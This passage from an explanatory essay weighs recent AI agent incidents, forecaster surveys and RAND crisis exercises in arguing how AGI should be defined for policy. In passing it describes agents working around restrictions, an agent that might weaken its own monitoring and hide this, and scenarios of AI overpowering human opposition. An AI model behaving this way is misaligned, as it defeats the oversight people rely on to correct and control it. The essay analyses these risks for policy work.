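The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. Suppose somebody had given a 10 percent chance that AI agents will one day overpower humanity. They might think incidents like these were 90 percent likely if that is true and 60 percent likely if it isn't, since careless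 agents would cause many of them either way. The incidents should then raise their estimate only to about 14 percent:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

(The numbers are invented, and someone who found the incidents more surprising would move further.)

The same incidents are more directly relevant to smaller disasters, which forecasters already consider likely. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters' median was 70 percent. They most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks.

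*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another survey, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarises one of the survey's results as a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. Neither forecast depends on anyone building AGI.

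### The case for a demanding threshold

Someone who worries mainly about extinction can accept all of this and still want a demanding definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) targets superintelligence rather than every system that could help a hacker. In support, it cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI can outperform humans at all tasks.

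The argument is that people can usually recover from what weaker systems do by patching the software, restoring the data or switching the system off. To end humanity, an AI would have to defeat people who were trying to stop it. The tournament's sceptics stressed that the logistics are daunting, that millions of people live in remote places, and that people would defend themselves. The worried forecasters replied that an AI might keep improving itself until it found a way, and that it would need to succeed only once. Both sides were arguing about systems far stronger than any that existed.

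On this view, the definition should require that AI can automate AI research or overpower human opposition. The ability to overpower human opposition is very close to the danger itself, so the premise that AGI is hazardous needs little further support, but a government that waited for proof of this ability would get it too late. Automated AI research is less dangerous in itself, but it might quickly make AI too capable for people to control. Researchers could see this automation coming by measuring how much of their work AI was doing.

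If the gravest danger starts only at such a threshold, the limited damage in 2026 is not reassuring either, because it came from weaker agents. People also hear about the agents that get caught, so one that weakened its monitoring and hid this well might never have appeared among the 19 cases.

The argument is weaker where it treats the incidents as irrelevant. An AI that took power would need both the ability to beat people and a tendency to get round the limits they set. The incidents are fairly direct evidence that today's models have this tendency, though they are poor evidence of the ability. If developers could train the tendency away, the same level of ability would be less dangerous.

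Participants at a convening described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), including two members of Congress and national security experts, broadly agreed that the risks do not depend on a single technological milestone. This view fits the harms of 2026 well, but it doesn't rule out a threshold for extinction, which no one has been able to observe.

### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has done a limited test of whether the choice of definition affects what people decide. Its "Day After AGI" exercises put participants in an imagined crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, with participants from government, research and industry.

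*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which ten to sixteen people play members of the US National Security Council. They hear about a crisis, discuss what to do, learn how the crisis has developed, and then recommend a response to the President. Four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", involved seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

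The definition mattered in one scenario, "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times. Players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company asked for government support, saying it had crossed a performance threshold that it considered AGI.

In the exercises described in *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Players who thought AGI would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety than about falling behind were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Sarma and colleagues, who date the exercises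 to 2024, write that the recommendations "varied dramatically" with the definition and the time available.

The RAND exercise is the most direct evidence that definitions of AGI have practical consequences, since experienced people heard the same briefing and gave conflicting advice. But the players used their own definitions rather than ones RAND assigned, so the definitions may not have caused the advice. Someone might think of AGI as a decisive weapon because they already favoured a race with China. RAND could test this by randomly assigning each group a different written definition and keeping the rest of the scenario the same.

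In "Robot Insurgency", players responded to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, without knowing who was responsible. Their advice depended on who the attacker was, not on whether the AI qualified as AGI. They saw an attack by China as an act of war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They also identified measures worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

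### Which property to track for which decision

The players in "Two Moonshots" needed to know how long an advantage would last, and the players in "Robot Insurgency" needed to know who was attacking. An agreed definition of AGI would not have helped either group much. The properties worth putting in a definition also depend on the decision being made.

| Decision | What the definition should track |
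|---|---|
| How strictly to protect a model from misuse | Particular skills, such as building cyberattacks or biological weapons, however general the model is |
| Whether to let an agent act alone on live systems | How often it works around restrictions, and what it has access to |
| Whether to slow or halt the development of stronger AI | How much AI research AI can do, and whether people could still stop the systems that result |
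| How to respond to a rival country's breakthrough | What the system lets that country do, and for how long others will be unable to match it |
| When to expand retraining or support for workers | Measured changes in employment and productivity |

Sarma and colleagues tie security rules and labor policy to different stages of AI's development. A dangerous capability can do harm before many people use it, so security rules have to be based on what AI can do. Policies on work and education can wait for effects on the economy, which take longer to appear and are easier to measure. They think support for innovation shouldn't depend on AGI forecasts at all.

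The danger a system poses depends on the access and oversight people give it as well as on its ability. The Medicare breach and the false police tip were possible because the agents could reach live websites. After its own investigation, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could do without deciding how intelligent Claude was.

A threshold for slowing development has to leave time to act. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking any plan that assumes slow progress if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either event could happen well before a system is able to overpower anyone. If a safeguard takes two years to build, a definition that AI meets only one year before the danger arrives is too demanding to serve as the threshold, even if it describes the dangerous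 system accurately.

Governments could instead set a threshold on the computing power used to train a model, which is easier to observe than what the model can do. Sarma and colleagues recommend this only as a supplement. Two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in ability, and a developer can stay just below the threshold.
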